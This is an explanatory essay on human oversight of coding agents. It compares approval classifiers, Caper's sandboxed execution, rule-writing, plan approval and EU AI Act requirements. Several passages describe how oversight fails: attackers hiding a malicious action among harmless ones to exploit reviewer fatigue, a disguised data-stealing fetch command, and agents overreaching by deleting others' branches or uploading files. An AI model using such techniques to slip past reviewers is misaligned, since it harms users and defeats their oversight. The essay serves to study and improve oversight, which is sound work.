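Wang and colleagues also argue from industry practice. In April 2026, they found that none of 21 production systems relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made a classifier the default, although auto mode still falls back to asking the user after repeated blocks.

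People and classifiers also share a weakness, since both usually judge a command by its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command might remove only the build files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

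The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. On 102 tasks in which the researchers had hidden the damage inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% for Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. Each of these tasks also had a harmless version with the same command, and Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. One of the six systems, auto mode, ran with a substitute classifier model, so its result may not match the product's. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it cuts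 off outside connections and can't show what a command would do on a shared server.

Simon Willison would rather limit what an agent can reach. He describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the program that fetches the files also steals the user's data. A human approver would see the same command and probably allow it.

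If the agent has no password for the shared server, it can't delete branches there, so neither a classifier nor a tired developer has to stop it. But the developer then has to delete the old branches by hand.

### The argument for redesigning oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw a different lesson from inattentive approvers, arguing that current agents put people in a position where almost anyone would fail. Users have to pursue their own goals, follow fast-moving technical detail and judge each action as an expert would, usually in an interface that wasn't built for these tasks.

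Mitchell and colleagues build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. The more an automated system handles, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system needs help. They think agents make this worse. If developers train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals could teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

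Proposed remedies include asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, grouping related changes so that people can review them together, and using breaks and rotation. Another proposal is to choose an approver who doesn't benefit from the approval. The developer at lunch, for example, wants the tests fixed, so they have a reason to let the upload through.

This position paper doesn't test the remedies, and much of its evidence that people lose skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. An interface redesign can also make people more confident without making them meaningfully more accurate, as one study found. The irony of automation is still a problem for auto mode, because a developer who gets one request a week may be rested but will know little about what the agent has been doing.

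Wang and colleagues describe approval at the time of each action as a trade-off between fatigue and security. Fifteen of the 21 systems they studied used this kind of approval. They rate its protection as strong because every sensitive action needs explicit consent, but say it turns users into "OK-button machines", since a single coding task can produce dozens of prompts. The rating is too generous if people approve without looking, because the approval step guarantees only that someone answered.

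*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to some number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, asking the reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about only 64% of actions reduced that to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous requests arrived.

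An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the malicious one got through 40% of the time when the gate sent the reviewer roughly 88% of routine actions, and never when it sent roughly 26%.

These results follow from the assumed decline in reliability, and nobody has fitted the curve to data from real people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is especially doubtful, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in their sessions. If people start that low, asking less often won't be enough, and the requests also have to change.

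Both sides therefore want fewer routine prompts. Their disagreement is about the actions that remain, where the best choice depends on what the system asks of the person:

| Approach | What the person has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan | Judge several steps together | Before the agent starts |
| Write rules | Decide about actions that may never come up | Before the agent starts |
| Answer only about irreversible actions | Judge a few serious actions | When the agent proposes one |
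| Confirm a spoken answer on a screen | Stop, read and tap | After saying "yes" |

### Approving a plan

Reviewing a plan takes one longer decision, made while the developer is still at their desk. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands.

The agent may depart from the approved plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. That trust is reasonable only if the gate compares each action with the plan and stops any that don't fit.

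In the example of the two blocked actions, the agent could first list the branches on the shared server, since that changes nothing, and then present a plan naming the ones it would delete. The developer could then notice the colleague's branch before leaving for lunch. A plan that read only "delete old branches" would be no better than the vague request discussed earlier.

The plan probably wouldn't mention uploading the log file. That step came up only after the agent started investigating the failed tests, so it would need a separate check.

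### Writing rules in advance

Rules could settle a decision before the agent proposes anything. To test this, Yan compared three groups, totaling 113 people, on the same simulated day of 11 required actions and 7 overreaching ones.

One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting things or reading private data.

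| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. Yan estimates that they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. The gap between the rules group and the model-screened group is less certain. Yan later added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, but the result was similar in the original random sample.

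Participants usually chose "ask", so only 26 of the 140 rules decided a matter in advance, 16 with "never" and 10 with "allow". For private data, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action and no required ones, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules, and it was sensible to leave the decision for later.

The reason they later approved so many actions is less clear. When a rule sent an overreaching action back to them, they allowed it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Setting rules may have made them feel protected. But the prompts went only to people who had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, and those people may have been more willing to allow it from the start. Some participants did change their minds, approving the action in 24 of the 56 cases where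 they had earlier said the assistant should never take such an action.

In the group with the screening model, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. Automatically blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three of the 11 required actions (27%). When participants decided, 96.9% of the required actions went ahead, including most of those the model had flagged.

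A rule that forbids sending project files to outside sites would stop the upload without interrupting the developer's lunch. Broad rules are less useful for the deletion. "Never delete branches" would prevent the tidying the developer asked for, and "ask before deleting" would just send a request to the phone. A narrower rule, such as "delete only branches I created", would protect the colleague's work and let the agent continue.

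Software could help people write such rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what data 205 people would let an agent share, and trained a model that predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy. That may be accurate enough to draft a rule for someone to check. It is a weak basis for deciding without that check, because the model predicts what a person would say, and people sometimes say "yes" to things they would regret.

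### Asking only about actions that can't be undone

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people can't approve every action an agent takes during a long task. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. If an agent proves reliable, the system can ask less often.

Under this approach, people make few decisions, but each one needs thought. It also requires software that can identify irreversible actions, and the text of a command may not show whether it can be undone. Caper's method helps with local commands because it shows what a command did and can restore the earlier state if the command did harm. This makes more actions reversible, so fewer need a person's decision.

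The developer's upload clearly warrants asking a person, since nobody can be sure of getting a file back once an outside site has a copy. A system like Caper would catch the attempted connection before anything left the machine, and could include in the question the destination and the files the program had read.

It is less clear whether the system should ask before the deletion. If the agent saved a copy of every branch first, the developer could restore any that turned out to matter, so a system that asked only about irreversible actions might let the deletion through. But the colleague could still spend an afternoon looking for the missing branch, so the system should also ask when an action affects other people. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. That would suit a developer at a desk better than one whose phone is in a coat pocket,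 who could miss the countdown.

### Confirming a spoken "yes" on a screen

A system that accepts speech could require a second step for serious actions. The spoken "yes" would only open the request on the developer's phone, where they would read the real command and tap to approve it. If the software misheard "don't allow it" or took a stray "yeah" as an answer, nothing would run without the tap. An attacker with a cloned voice would also need the phone.

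If the developer said "yes, the first one", the phone could show two cards, one naming the branches the agent wanted to delete and the other naming the log file and the outside site. The developer could then tap the action they meant. A trusted program would have to write both cards to preserve consent integrity.

Anyone holding an unlocked phone could complete both steps. A second device, such as a security key, would protect against a stolen phone but would give the developer something else to carry.

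No published study appears to have tested whether a screen improves approvals that begin with speech. A screen should help with mishearing and ambiguity, because it replaces the spoken answer with a tap on a specific request. It may do little to make people more attentive, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though it was on a screen.

The extra effort also defeats much of the purpose of a voice assistant. Someone who is driving can't safely read a command, so the action has to wait. If the system demanded a second step for every test run, people would soon tap without reading or turn the feature off. A second step makes most sense for the few actions that could do lasting damage, and the developer's two requests are both good candidates.

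### What European law requires of overseers

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context, and the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse its decisions and stop it safely. The article also requires that they be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias.

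For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the law also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions allowed for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person helps less if neither one pays attention. Two people who independently caught dangerous requests at the same low rate as Anthropic's testers would together catch about 25% of them.

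High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, but an agent that tidies a code project wouldn't do so merely because it can delete branches.

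*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on AI providers and paying too little attention to design and context as causes of the bias. It also describes the awareness requirement as hard to enforce. A warning about automation bias is easy to supply but won't do much for someone who must answer hundreds of similar requests a day.

A company might keep a log of approvals to show that people oversaw its agent, but the log would show only that someone pressed a button. In Yan's study, participants in the rules group personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, so a log would record human consent for 90% of them. In Anthropic's experiment, it would contain 910 approvals of a dangerous command, with nothing to distinguish them from careful decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of failure "oversight saturation" and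 warns that it can happen unnoticed long before anything breaks.

Response times give some evidence of whether a person read the request. Someone who approves a long script after two seconds hasn't read it, but someone who takes two minutes may have been doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend longer on more complex actions and whether they catch errors that the company has planted. They also point out that this is workplace surveillance. A company could use the same records to rate its employees, who might then delay their approvals to appear careful.
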